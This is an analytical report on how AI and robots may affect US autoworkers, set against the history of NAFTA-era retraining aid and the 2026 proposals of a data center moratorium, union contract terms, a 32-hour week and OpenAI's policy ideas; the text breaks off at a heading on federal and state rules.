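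Employment is rising at assembly plants and falling at parts plants. In September 2026, vehicle assembly plants had 298,800 workers, 10,100 more than a year earlier. Parts makers had 514,000, down 7,800, and makers of vehicle bodies and trailers lost 3,000. Missouri gained the most assembly jobs of the states listed, and Michigan gained 2,300 by October despite the layoffs at Factory ZERO.

Michigan's suppliers have done much worse. They employed about 125,000 people at the start of 2023 and just under 110,000 in February 2026, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation (2026). Possible causes include automation, imported parts and the retreat from electric cars. After GM cut production at Factory ZERO, the supplier Avancez laid off 143 workers and Dana closed a plant that employed 200.

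Weekly hours in the industry have changed far more than the number of jobs. Production workers averaged 46.0 hours a week in October 2026, up from 42.8 a year earlier. The total hours worked in car plants rose by roughly 8% or 9%, mainly because companies gave existing workers longer weeks. That total would probably be falling if carmakers were already replacing people on a large scale.

Fain complained to the UAW convention that fewer workers were putting in longer hours for less money. The first two claims fit what happened in parts plants over the year to September, when the number of workers fell and their average week grew by two hours. Total hours worked there rose by about 3%, so the companies needed more labour and got it from fewer people.

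Assembly plants added workers and hours. Average pay across the industry rose $2.21 in the year to October, to $34.76 an hour, though overtime accounts for some of that. Fain was right about the longer hours, but the latest figures do not support his claim about pay, at least before inflation.

### Whether productivity has soared

Fain also told the convention that productivity had soared, partly because of AI. The official measure is output per hour of labour, adjusted for price changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it for assembly plants in *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* and for parts in a separate series. Both set the 2017 level at 100.

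| Year | Vehicle assembly | Vehicle parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| 2007 | 100.5 | 87.2 |
| 2015 | 119.2 | 103.3 |
| 2019 | 99.2 | 100.3 |
| 2024 | 98.3 | 113.8 |

Output per hour has risen by 87% in assembly and more than doubled in parts manufacturing since the year before NAFTA took effect. The UAW calculates that car workers' real pay fell over much the same period, so Fain's complaint that workers did not share in the gains is strong for the NAFTA period as a whole.

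The case that AI is cutting jobs in car plants is much weaker. Assembly productivity peaked in 2015 and by 2024 was 18% lower, slightly below its 2007 level. Almost none of the growth in assembly productivity came in the years when AI was improving fastest. But in parts plants, productivity rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2024 and another 4.6% in 2025. The 2025 increase was the largest in any big manufacturing industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

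Productivity has risen and employment has fallen at parts plants, as would happen with automation, so they fit Fain's warning better than assembly plants do. But companies could produce the same figures by closing their least efficient factories. The bureau cautions that output per hour also reflects how fully a company uses its plants, how it organizes work and how hard people work. A plant such as Factory ZERO, built to make far more trucks than GM can sell, can have low productivity even if it is full of new machines.

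Fain has better evidence from the wider economy about who receives the gains. Quartz (2026) reported that workers' pay and benefits made up 53.7% of output in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. That figure covers far more than car plants, and it doesn't show whether AI caused the decline.

In October, Fain attacked GM for announcing that it would return $20 billion to shareholders by buying back its own shares. In *Statement from UAW President Shawn Fain on Corporate Greed at GM*, Fain (2026) said the company was investing only half as much in factories and equipment, that its plants were underused, and that it had not built a new one in the country for 20 years. On this account, GM's workers are at risk because the company spends too little on their plants, which is a different danger from a rush to automate. Both dangers could be real, since even a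 modest investment budget can cover cobots.

### What studies of robots and AI have found

The best-known study of earlier robots, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. It found that adding one robot for every 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Faber and colleagues later used much the same method to study robots and Chinese imports.

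Suppose a local area has 100,000 workers and 150,000 residents of working age, and its factories add 100 robots. A drop of 0.2 percentage points in the share of those residents in work would mean about 300 fewer people with jobs, or three for each robot. The 300 would include people whose work depended on factory wages, such as shop assistants. Like Faber and colleagues' study, this one is good evidence that older robots harmed car-making areas, but it is a poor guide to the effect of cobots or humanoid robots.

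Research on AI in factories is newer and less certain. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that companies adopting AI for production tended to buy more industrial robots and reduce their workforces, and that their productivity fell at first. Companies that had adopted AI earlier and survived grew more strongly later.

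This pattern could help explain how car plants can install new technology for years without raising output per hour. It also partly supports Fain's fear, because the job cuts came before the gains that might pay for new hiring. But the surveys cover all manufacturing and end before companies began using current AI models.

### Office work, and jobs created by demand for AI

AI may affect office and engineering staff sooner than assemblers, because employers need only software to use it for desk work. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service. Stellantis is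 bringing AI into both kinds of work under its agreement with Microsoft.

None of this is a count of the office jobs carmakers have cut because of AI. The official total for the industry doesn't separate engineers from assemblers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does count workers by occupation in transport equipment manufacturing, but that sector also includes aircraft and ships. In 2025 it employed 371,650 team assemblers and 31,460 mechanical engineers, so a robot that could do assembly work would threaten far more jobs than a program that designs parts.

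Demand for AI also creates some factory work, because data centers need electricity and equipment to store it. Ford announced in December 2025 that it would convert its battery plant in Glendale, Kentucky, to make storage batteries for data centers and the electricity grid. It laid off about 1,600 workers there and planned to hire 2,100 for the new business. The laid-off workers would have to wait for the conversion and then get hired again.

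GM's battery venture with the South Korean company LG laid off 1,550 workers temporarily at its plants in Ohio and Tennessee, and another 550 indefinitely, when sales of electric cars fell. It has since recalled workers in Tennessee to make cells for energy storage, CBT News reported. Data centers buy these batteries, but power companies also buy them to store wind and solar energy, so it isn't clear how many of these jobs exist because of AI.

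GM's recent investment in engine plants has even less to do with AI. According to Fortune (2026), the company is putting $300 million into transmissions at Romulus, Michigan, and $150 million into engine parts at Saginaw. These are for petrol pickups, large SUVs and Corvettes, not for generators at data centers. GM is also closing a battery assembly plant at Brownstown, near Detroit, as it returns to petrol vehicles (Dnistran, *GM Is Closing Its Detroit EV Battery Plant*, October). The effect of changing demand for electric cars on the industry's recent hiring and firing is much easier to see than any effect of AI.

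### Sanders's ten-year forecast

Senator Sanders has gone further than Fain. Without protections for workers, he said, "in 10 years the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist". Taken literally, this means almost all of the country's nearly 13 million manufacturing jobs would disappear by 2036.

Employers would have to eliminate an average of more than 100,000 of those jobs a month. Between 2000 and 2010, when Chinese imports were surging, manufacturing lost about 50,000 jobs a month from all causes. It lost 2,000 in May 2026 and gained 3,000 in June, according to Manufacturing Dive.

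Sanders could answer that job losses need not come evenly. Companies might take several years to make humanoid robots reliable and then install them very quickly, so steady employment in 2026 doesn't refute him. Hyundai wants to be able to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028. At that rate, it would build 240,000 in eight years. If each did the work of two people, they could replace about half of the workers who now make vehicles and parts in the United States. Replacing all of the country's manufacturing workers, at two per robot, would take more than six million robots.

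To make the same number of cars with a tenth of the labour, car plants would have to raise productivity, measured as output per hour, tenfold. Doing that in ten years would require growth of about 26% a year. Between 1993 and 2015, the best long period in the official figures, assembly productivity grew by less than 4% a year. A smaller increase could still be disastrous for UAW members, since doubling productivity without selling more cars would eliminate half the work.

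The most useful figures to watch are total hours worked and output per hour, taken together, because a fall in hours alone could mean that people are buying fewer cars, as at Factory ZERO. Sanders's forecast would begin to look credible if hours fell sharply while output held steady, and productivity rose well past its 2015 peak for several years in a row. The number of team assemblers should then also fall quickly from its 2025 level.

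If Atlas is still mainly sorting parts at the end of 2030, and car plants need about as many hours of labour as they do now, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong, because employers would have only about five years left to remove nearly all of the work. Hyundai's Georgia plant will offer an earlier indication, because the company has said it expects to employ about 8,000 people there. If the plant reached full production with far fewer, that would be a serious warning.

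## Whether retraining and aid reached displaced workers

Fain has little faith in the help autoworkers would get finding other jobs if robots replaced them. According to the Miami Herald, he said on Capitol Hill that "we were also told we'd get retrained" if NAFTA's new jobs did not appear.

President Clinton did promise retraining. In remarks printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993), he conceded that NAFTA's opponents had made a "legitimate point" about it. He spoke after the House of Representatives had passed the agreement, which left them with much less leverage. He asked the coalition behind NAFTA to help him pass a "world-class reemployment system" early the next year, so that workers would be able "always to get the training they need".

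Congress did attach a narrower programme to NAFTA itself, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which had offered training and income support to workers displaced by imports since 1962. TAA already had a poor reputation, and unions had taken to calling it "burial insurance". In its first six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received, according to Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history for the research group Equitable Growth. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 the programme covered about 700,000 people, largely because of layoffs in the car and steel industries. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%.

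The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned before NAFTA's ratification that TAA was often slow to reach workers, did not link training to job openings and had no system for measuring results. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1994) found that the new programme was faster but still did not require states to track what happened to participants.

### How a worker got help

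The NAFTA programme ran alongside TAA from January 1994 until Congress ended it as a separate scheme in 2002. It covered people who lost their jobs because imports from Mexico or Canada rose, or because their employer moved production there. TAA at that time covered imports from any country but not plant moves. A worker who qualified for both had to choose one. The steps were similar in each, and under the NAFTA programme they went like this:

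1. **Petition.** Three or more workers, or a representative such as their union, applied to the governor of their state, who had ten days to make a preliminary finding.
2. **Certification.** The Labor Department had another 30 days to decide whether trade had cost the group its jobs. In import cases, investigators could survey the company's customers to see whether they had switched to foreign goods.
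3. **Training.** Each worker had to enrol in an approved course by the 16th week of unemployment benefits or the sixth week after certification, whichever came later. The programme paid for up to 104 weeks.
4. **Income support.** Once ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, a worker in training could draw the same amount for 52 more.

In 2002 Congress added wage insurance to TAA for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $28 an hour to $20 would get $160 for each 40-hour week and reach the limit after about 14 months.

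A worker on a two-year course could run out of income support six months before finishing. Congress later extended the combined payments to 117 weeks, and in some cases 130, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2014).

The enrolment deadline caused trouble from the start. In one state GAO visited, officials took two weeks to tell workers they qualified, which left the workers two weeks to choose a course before classes began. Elsewhere, workers who tested below high-school graduation level in reading and maths went straight into college courses. Another group missed both deadlines because the Labor Department had certified them before their final layoff.

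### How many people it reached

GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2000) compared the number of workers certified under the two programmes with the number who used each benefit:

| Fiscal years 1995–99 | Workers |
|---|---|
| Certified | 832,499 |
| Received basic income support | 155,806 |
| Entered training | 145,836 |
| Received help to relocate | 4,737 |

On these figures, fewer than one certified worker in five entered training. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because some workers were counted twice. About 260,000 of the certifications came from the NAFTA programme, and the Labor Department estimated that TAA also covered three-quarters of those workers. Counting them only once leaves about 637,000 people, 23% of whom entered training. That estimate still includes some certified workers who never lost their jobs, and it counts some trainees in more than one year.

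Many workers had good reasons to skip training, especially in the late 1990s, when other jobs were plentiful. But some states had waiting lists or suspended training because federal money arrived late. The two programmes spent $390 million on courses over the five years, or about $2,700 per trainee.

Records for about 6,000 people who left the programmes in 1999 show that 75% found work, but only 56% of those earned at least four-fifths of their old wage. So about two in five of all the people leaving found a job that paid that much.

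Many people who lost work to trade were never certified for aid. Choi and colleagues, who compared the counties most and least exposed to NAFTA, estimate that petitions for aid covered only about 5% of the job losses and that new disability benefits equaled less than 10%. Both estimates compare one year's claims with job losses accumulated since 1993, so the aid probably reached more people over the whole period. But even four times as many petitions would cover only a fifth of the losses. Public Citizen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Database* cites a similar Peterson Institute estimate that fewer than 10% of workers who lost jobs in the industries facing heavy import competition got help from TAA.

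Workers at auto suppliers fared especially badly, and parts makers employ far more people than assembly plants. The Clinton administration had said it would help workers whom NAFTA hurt indirectly, such as people making bumpers for a car that lost sales to imports. By 1999 the Labor Department had approved aid for just 3,718 of these workers nationwide.

Towns got even less help. Congress set up a fund for places that lost jobs to NAFTA, but officials took more than three years to start paying out, and the fund received less than $45 million in total. That would have been about $60,000 per county if spread evenly over the roughly 730 most exposed counties. According to the UAW, towns could not pay for community support themselves because they had less tax revenue.

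### Whether it helped the people who took part

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes a national evaluation that the Labor Department commissioned. The researchers could not assign aid at random because everyone who qualified was entitled to it. Instead, they matched programme users covered by certifications from late 2005 to late 2006 with ineligible unemployed people who were similar in age, education, earnings, previous job, local area and other characteristics. They followed both groups for four years.

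Sixty-six percent of participants trained, compared with 27% of the others, and they earned less while they were studying. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, earning $3,300 less than unemployed people in general and about the same as people who had used up their unemployment benefits. Their total income over the four years was lower, even counting the aid. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were employed in the fourth year, only 37% were working in that occupation.

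The evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, as Leibenluft reports. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the findings in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* to argue that Congress should let the programme expire. D'Amico and Schochet were more cautious, and thought the benefits would outweigh the costs if TAA made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass. Fain would be unlikely to count that as a benefit, because he believes that assurances of such aid helped to sell NAFTA.

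The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result with a different comparison in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). The Labor Department gave each petition to one of several investigators, and some of them approved far more cases than others. Two groups of workers laid off from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting aid because different investigators handled their petitions. Hyman used this variation, which comes close to a random experiment, to study about 300,000 workers in census earnings records covering roughly 20 years.

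Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during training. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from being employed more. In areas with high unemployment, the aid also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

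Three differences explain much of the gap between the two studies:

- **The comparison group.** People who sign up for two years of training may already have worse job prospects than others of the same age and education. Matching can miss this, whereas the luck of the investigator has nothing to do with it.
- **The length of the study.** Training costs a worker most at the beginning, and a four-year study captures nearly all of that cost but only some of the later earnings.
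- **The recession.** About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun. Many people in the comparison group had found jobs before it.

Hyman's method is better at isolating the effect of the aid, but it has limits that matter for car workers. His earnings data covered 24 states and Washington, D.C., but not Michigan or Ohio. He also left out people who earned more than $50,000 a year, which probably excluded many workers at the Detroit Three. His result applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator decided the outcome. Almost any investigator would have approved a plant that had openly moved to Mexico.

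Although their headline findings differ, both studies found that people who trained did better than people who only drew income support. Hyman found that the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that, to come out ahead, participants would have to earn at least $757 to $2,124 more every year from the fifth year until retirement. If their gains faded as quickly as those in Hyman's study, many would not.

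The evidence for wage insurance is stronger. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the eligibility cutoff at age 50. According to Leibenluft, they found that those who qualified were 8% to 17% more likely to be employed over the next two years and earned $18,000 more over four years. The policy brought the government more revenue than it cost, but few people used it in its early years.

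### The end of the programme

TAA depended on Congress renewing it, usually as part of a bargain over a trade bill. President Biden asked for an extension, but Congress did not act and the programme lapsed in 2022. Since then it has served only workers approved earlier, and the second Trump administration has proposed closing it altogether. Because of the lapse, the Labor Department could not certify new groups of workers when Stellantis moved production from Belvidere to Mexico in 2023, even though Congress had this kind of layoff in mind in 1993.

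Leibenluft also describes research linking the aid to votes. In the 2004 election, the governing party lost more votes from job losses to foreign competition than from other job losses, and the effect was larger where the government had turned down more workers for aid. In 2016, counties where a higher share of aid applications had been approved gave Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote. Counties differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of earnings, but it fits Fain's belief that broken promises caused some of the working class's anger.

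### What carries over to AI

An aid programme for people displaced by AI would first have to identify them. In 1994 Labor Department officials told GAO that they could decide NAFTA cases quickly because many involved production moving abroad, which was easier to verify than damage from imports. Automation rarely produces evidence as clear as a plant closing in one country and a new one opening in another.

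At Factory ZERO, for example, an investigator would have to determine how many laid-off workers had lost their chance of recall because of GM's cobots rather than weak sales, and then identify them. If a company replaced workers with machines as they retired, there would be no layoffs to report.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would apply, individually or as a group, with details of their own layoff. With the list, they would not have to trace their job loss to a particular machine. But a list that included team assemblers would also cover some who had lost their jobs because people were buying fewer cars.

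Leibenluft would improve support for everyone who loses a job, mostly regardless of cause, with extra help for people facing unusual harm. He thinks it would be perverse to give someone who lost a well-paid job to AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The history of TAA supports his view, because Congress and the program's administrators worried so much about helping the wrong people that they failed to reach many of those it was meant to help. The drawback is cost. President Nixon proposed a similar change in 1973, replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for all, but TAA outlasted his presidency.

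Choosing what to retrain for may be harder still. According to Hyman, the jobs people most often trained for under TAA between 2001 and 2007 included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Software can now do much of the clerical and transcription work. Some people laid off from making men's clothing retrained as sewing machine operators, which left them exposed to the same foreign competition.

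Hyman suspects that the gains from training faded because the new skills went out of date. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, which suggests that the gains from longer training might last longer. D'Amico and Schochet found no sign that course length mattered, though they did not test for cause and effect. If AI changes jobs faster than computers did, a two-year course becomes riskier, particularly for an assembler in her fifties.

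Wage insurance avoids some of this risk because it doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will last. A former assembler could take whatever work was available and recover part of the lost pay. But it only helps people who can find a job, and under the old rules the payments stopped after two years even if the lower wage was permanent.

The proposals from 2026 are still at an early stage. In a paper published in March, Leibenluft sets out principles for future programmes, including reliable funding, quick payment and more freedom for workers to choose their own paths, and calls for better data on where displacement is happening, which would help officials direct aid without waiting for petitions. Equitable Growth planned to follow the paper with detailed recommendations. With TAA closed to new applicants, a car worker replaced by a robot would have to rely mainly on ordinary unemployment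 benefits, which last 26 weeks in most states.

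## The safeguards proposed and what each would do

Most of the safeguards that unions and politicians discussed in 2026 would take effect before a company replaced any workers, unlike retraining and unemployment benefits, which help people who have already lost their jobs. The most drastic is the halt to building AI data centers that Sanders was promoting when he brought Fain and the other union leaders to Capitol Hill.

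### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026. A House version followed on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). From the day it became law, the bill would ban building new AI data centers and upgrading existing ones, though existing centers could keep running.

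The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* has two tests for what counts as an AI data center. One is whether the owner uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The other covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. AI chips need a lot of power and run hot, so the second test covers sites equipped for AI even if the owner claims another use for them.

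To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the government reviews AI products and approves them as safe before companies release them;
- workers benefit from the gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent AI from displacing people from their jobs and that share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- new data centers create union jobs, get no subsidies, and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and the communities around them can reject them.

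Taken literally, the second condition could keep the moratorium in place forever, because no law can guarantee that AI never puts anyone out of work. In practice, Congress would decide when it had done enough. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The moratorium would do little about robots in car plants. It restricts data centers, so GM could keep installing cobots at Factory ZERO. It might delay humanoid robots somewhat, because their developers train the AI in data centers and would have to compete for a fixed supply of computing power. They could not easily avoid this limit by building data centers abroad, because the bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI use to countries without comparable laws.

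A big assembly plant can draw more than 20 megawatts, so on a literal reading of the definition, a single powerful rack of servers could make the whole plant count as an AI data center, which its owner would be barred from upgrading. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would probably reject that reading.

The law that ended the moratorium could matter more to Fain's members than the moratorium itself. But the clause on preventing job losses mentions only AI, and robotics appears only in the broader condition about sharing the gains. Congress could satisfy that wording without restricting the conventional robots that have already eliminated jobs in car towns. The pressure to reach a deal would also fall mainly on companies that need new data centers, such as OpenAI and Meta, and much less on the carmakers that decide whether to replace assemblers.

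#### Whether Fain endorsed it

Fain seems to have shared the platform with Sanders without endorsing the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that only two of the leaders at the event, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, explicitly supported a slowdown. Weingarten later said of the teachers' union she leads, "We did not call for the moratorium." In May, UAW Region 8's *Senator Bernie Sanders Recognizes UAW Member Daughter at Press Conference* (2026) described the bill without taking a position on it.

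At the event, Fain said AI had to "work for the working class" or it would "not work at all", according to the AFT. That is a condition on how companies use AI, and someone could accept it and still oppose a construction ban. Fain also has a practical reason for caution about a ban, because carmakers' battery plants have begun making storage batteries that data centers buy.

#### The argument over construction jobs

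The strongest opposition within the labour movement comes from unions whose members build data centers. In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which has about 900,000 members, urged them to lobby Congress against any ban, saying it would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers".

Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, answered that a "short-term infusion" of union construction jobs was not worth the loss of many long-term ones, according to Truthout (2026). Most of the work on a site does end when the building opens, but electricians can move to the next site for as long as companies keep building, so their work may last for years. Shakir also assumes that stopping construction would save the long-term jobs. It would save assembly workers' jobs only if it delayed the robots or led to a law protecting those workers.

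Don Slaiman, an IBEW officer near Washington, D.C., has argued that if unions refuse data centers, the work will go to states where unions are weaker. This is a good argument against a ban in one state but a weak one against a national moratorium, which would apply in every state.

#### Where the bill stands

In August, Sanders was still the Senate bill's only sponsor and the bill was waiting in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). The November elections improved its chances because Democrats won control of both chambers. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

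Their party's leaders have been more careful. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its likely next chair. He told Siegel (2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*) that he would first seek federal rules on data centers and turn to a moratorium if that failed. Neither Hakeem Jeffries nor Chuck Schumer, the party's leaders in the House and Senate, supported a moratorium in July. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee, remained firmly against a moratorium after the election, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

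Both bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump, who wants more data centers, could then veto any bill that passed.

States and towns have moved much faster. By early December, five states had suspended approval of new data centers and about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). In November, voters approved 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict the projects. Even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who was once enthusiastic about data centers, halted approvals in August.

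This backlash may not help car workers much. Many opponents worry about mass layoffs, but also about electricity bills, water and pollution, and politicians find those complaints easier to meet. Pallone's proposed rules cover pollution, the choice of sites and the cost to electricity customers. Guthrie's modest bill, which his committee approved unanimously in July, would require states to consider making data centers pay for their own power infrastructure. A compromise along these lines could drop the conditions about jobs and still satisfy most of the public, ending the pressure for a moratorium.

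### What union contracts can do

UAW members' most direct protection is their contracts with the Detroit Three, which run until the end of April 2028. GM's 2019 contract set up a joint committee to discuss new technology, and in 2023 the union won the right to strike over plant closures. Neither lets workers veto the introduction of robots. The right to strike is a good defense against a threat to move a plant to Mexico, but a company can automate one workstation at a time without closing a plant.

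Other unions have won, or are demanding, more specific terms. The Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas has secured advance notice of new technology in casinos. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) also describes contracts that require studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to replicate them. The 2025 contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment and sets staffing conditions for partly automated machines. In South Korea, Hyundai's union warned in January 2026 that it would not accept humanoid robots in the company's plants without an agreement.

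Applying each kind of term to a car plant such as Factory ZERO shows how much they differ:

| Kind of term | Who has it or wants it | What it could mean in a car plant |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Culinary Union | The company warns the union before robots arrive, but can still install them |
| Work preservation | Unions likely to seek it in AI talks | The company trains its current workers to use the new machines, or keeps a set number of skilled workers |
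| Consent and payment | Screen actors | The company pays assemblers if it records their movements to train a robot |
| Limits on automation | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Some machines are off limits, and others come with staffing rules |
| Union approval | Hyundai's Korean union | No humanoid robots until the union agrees |

Advance notice would give the union time to bargain before the company spent money on the technology, which makes it a stronger safeguard than it looks. With such notice, laid-off workers at Factory ZERO might have learned whose jobs the cobots would do.

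Limits as strict as the dockworkers' would be harder for the UAW to win. A port strike quickly hurts importers, who have few other ways to bring in their goods, whereas car buyers can choose a Toyota if a strike makes Fords hard to find. Employers' lawyers told Bloomberg Government that companies also want contracts that leave them free to respond as AI changes. One of the lawyers, Adam Forman, said a company with that freedom would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects on workers.

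#### Plants without a union

Weingarten objected that bargaining leaves most people out. Without a law, she said, "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court". Only about 10% of American workers have a union, and the share is even lower in manufacturing.

The problem is worse for humanoid robots, because the companies with the boldest plans for them, Hyundai and Tesla, have no union at their American car plants. Hyundai's Korean union may keep Atlas out of Korean plants for a while, but the company intends to start using it in Georgia. A strict contract at GM could similarly protect GM's workers at first while non-union rivals automated and undercut them, a difficulty unions also faced after NAFTA.

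The usual reply is that contracts come first and laws follow. Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, told Bloomberg Government that what unions win in bargaining tends to create political pressure to extend the same rights to everyone. The UAW could also organize more of the industry, but workers at Volkswagen's Tennessee plant took a decade to win a union and a first contract, according to UAW (2026). At that pace, most non-union plants would have the robots before they had a union.

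#### The 2028 negotiations

AI is due to be a central issue in 2028, according to the Miami Herald, although neither Fain nor Shuler gave detailed demands at the June convention. It will have to compete with pensions and retirement health care, which are both expensive. A company could offer money for those in exchange for unrestricted use of robots, and older members might well accept, since they would retire on the pensions before most of the robots arrived.

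Fain has asked other unions to let their contracts expire at the same time, so that many workers could strike together on May Day 2028. Convention delegates voted to build towards that date. A joint strike would put far more pressure on politicians than one against GM alone, so it might answer Weingarten's objection. The unions would also have to agree on what they want from AI.

### A 32-hour week at the same pay

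Fain's best-known proposal is a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay, which would share the gains from new machines with workers as free time. Suppose an assembler earns $35 an hour, close to the industry's current average, or $1,400 for a 40-hour week. If she worked 32 hours, 20% fewer, for the same $1,400, each hour would cost the company $43.75, or 25% more.

If a car takes 20 hours of labour, the wages paid to build it rise from $700 to $875. To bring them back to $700, workers have to build the car in 16 hours, which means raising output per hour by 25%. Each worker would then build as many cars in a week as before.

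Smaller cuts in hours need smaller gains:

| Weekly hours for $1,400 | Cost per hour | Rise in output per hour that keeps labour cost per car the same |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $35.00 | None |
| 38 | $36.84 | 5.3% |
| 36 | $38.89 | 11.1% |
| 34 | $41.18 | 17.6% |
| 32 | $43.75 | 25% |

At their average pace from 1993 to 2015, assembly plants would need about six years to increase productivity by 25%. That gain would leave nothing for raises or higher profits, and the plants would first have to reverse the decline since 2015. Cutting the week by one hour each year would be more realistic, but productivity would still have to grow by roughly 3% a year for eight years.

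Fain could point out that productivity at assembly plants has already risen far more than 25% since 1993. That is a fair argument about what workers deserved, but those gains can't fund a shorter week now because the companies have long since used them for things such as profits and lower prices.

A 32-hour week could speed up the automation that Fain wants to control if it came before the gains in productivity. In the earlier example, the $60-an-hour machine was no threat to workers who cost $50 an hour. Cutting their week to 32 hours at the same pay would raise their cost to $62.50 an hour and make the machine cheaper. The shorter week is safer as part of a deal that lets the company bring in machines and gives workers the time saved.

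Long hours are another complication. At $35 an hour with time and a half after 40 hours, the industry's average 46-hour week pays $1,715. If overtime began after 32 hours at the new rate, the same week would pay about $2,319, or 35% more. Some members would welcome the money, but they would have no more free time than before.

Overtime would also cost the company $65.63 an hour instead of $52.50. That would give it a reason to hire more people, as supporters of a shorter week intend, and another reason to buy machines.

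In 2023 the UAW asked the Detroit Three for a 32-hour week and did not get it. Haglund expects the union to ask again. Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing home workers and runs the campaign group WorkFour, told Truthout that unions should put money and organizers behind any local fight over a 32-hour week. He also wants unions to find out whether workers would prefer something else, such as a basic income.

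### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Haglund reports that the proposal was part of a 13-page blueprint for policymakers and that the company meant it to reward workers for productivity gains from AI. Support from the maker of ChatGPT made the idea harder to dismiss as a union fantasy. But the proposal would cost OpenAI very little, because other employers would pay for most of the shorter weeks.

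The blueprint also included a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Every citizen would then own a small part of the machines, which partly addresses the socialist complaint about who owns them.

A fund like this would struggle to make up for lost jobs. If it held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get around $118 a year, while an assembler on $35 an hour earns about $73,000. NAFTA had the same imbalance, and sharing the gains more evenly would not fix it. The fund would have to be vastly bigger or pay more to people who had lost their work.

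OpenAI's third idea was a tax on robots, which could protect jobs directly if it applied to each machine. If a machine costs $45 an hour and a worker $50, a tax of more than $5 an hour makes the worker cheaper. Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a robot, including whether to count driverless forklifts or cameras that inspect paint. They would also have to tax cars from highly automated foreign plants, or companies would have a new reason to move abroad.

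Haglund describes the aim as shifting more of the financial burden to AI companies, which could mean a tax on their profits instead. That would raise money for displaced workers without making any particular robot more expensive, so it would do less to keep people in their jobs.

All these ideas would share out the gains once AI has arrived, without giving workers a say in whether it does. OpenAI has meanwhile joined a campaign to prevent data center moratoriums, the one safeguard that would slow its own growth. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the company among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a group formed to head off moratoriums in seven states. Fain can accept Altman's support for a shorter work week, but the two men disagree about who should make the decisions about AI.

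### Federal and state rules

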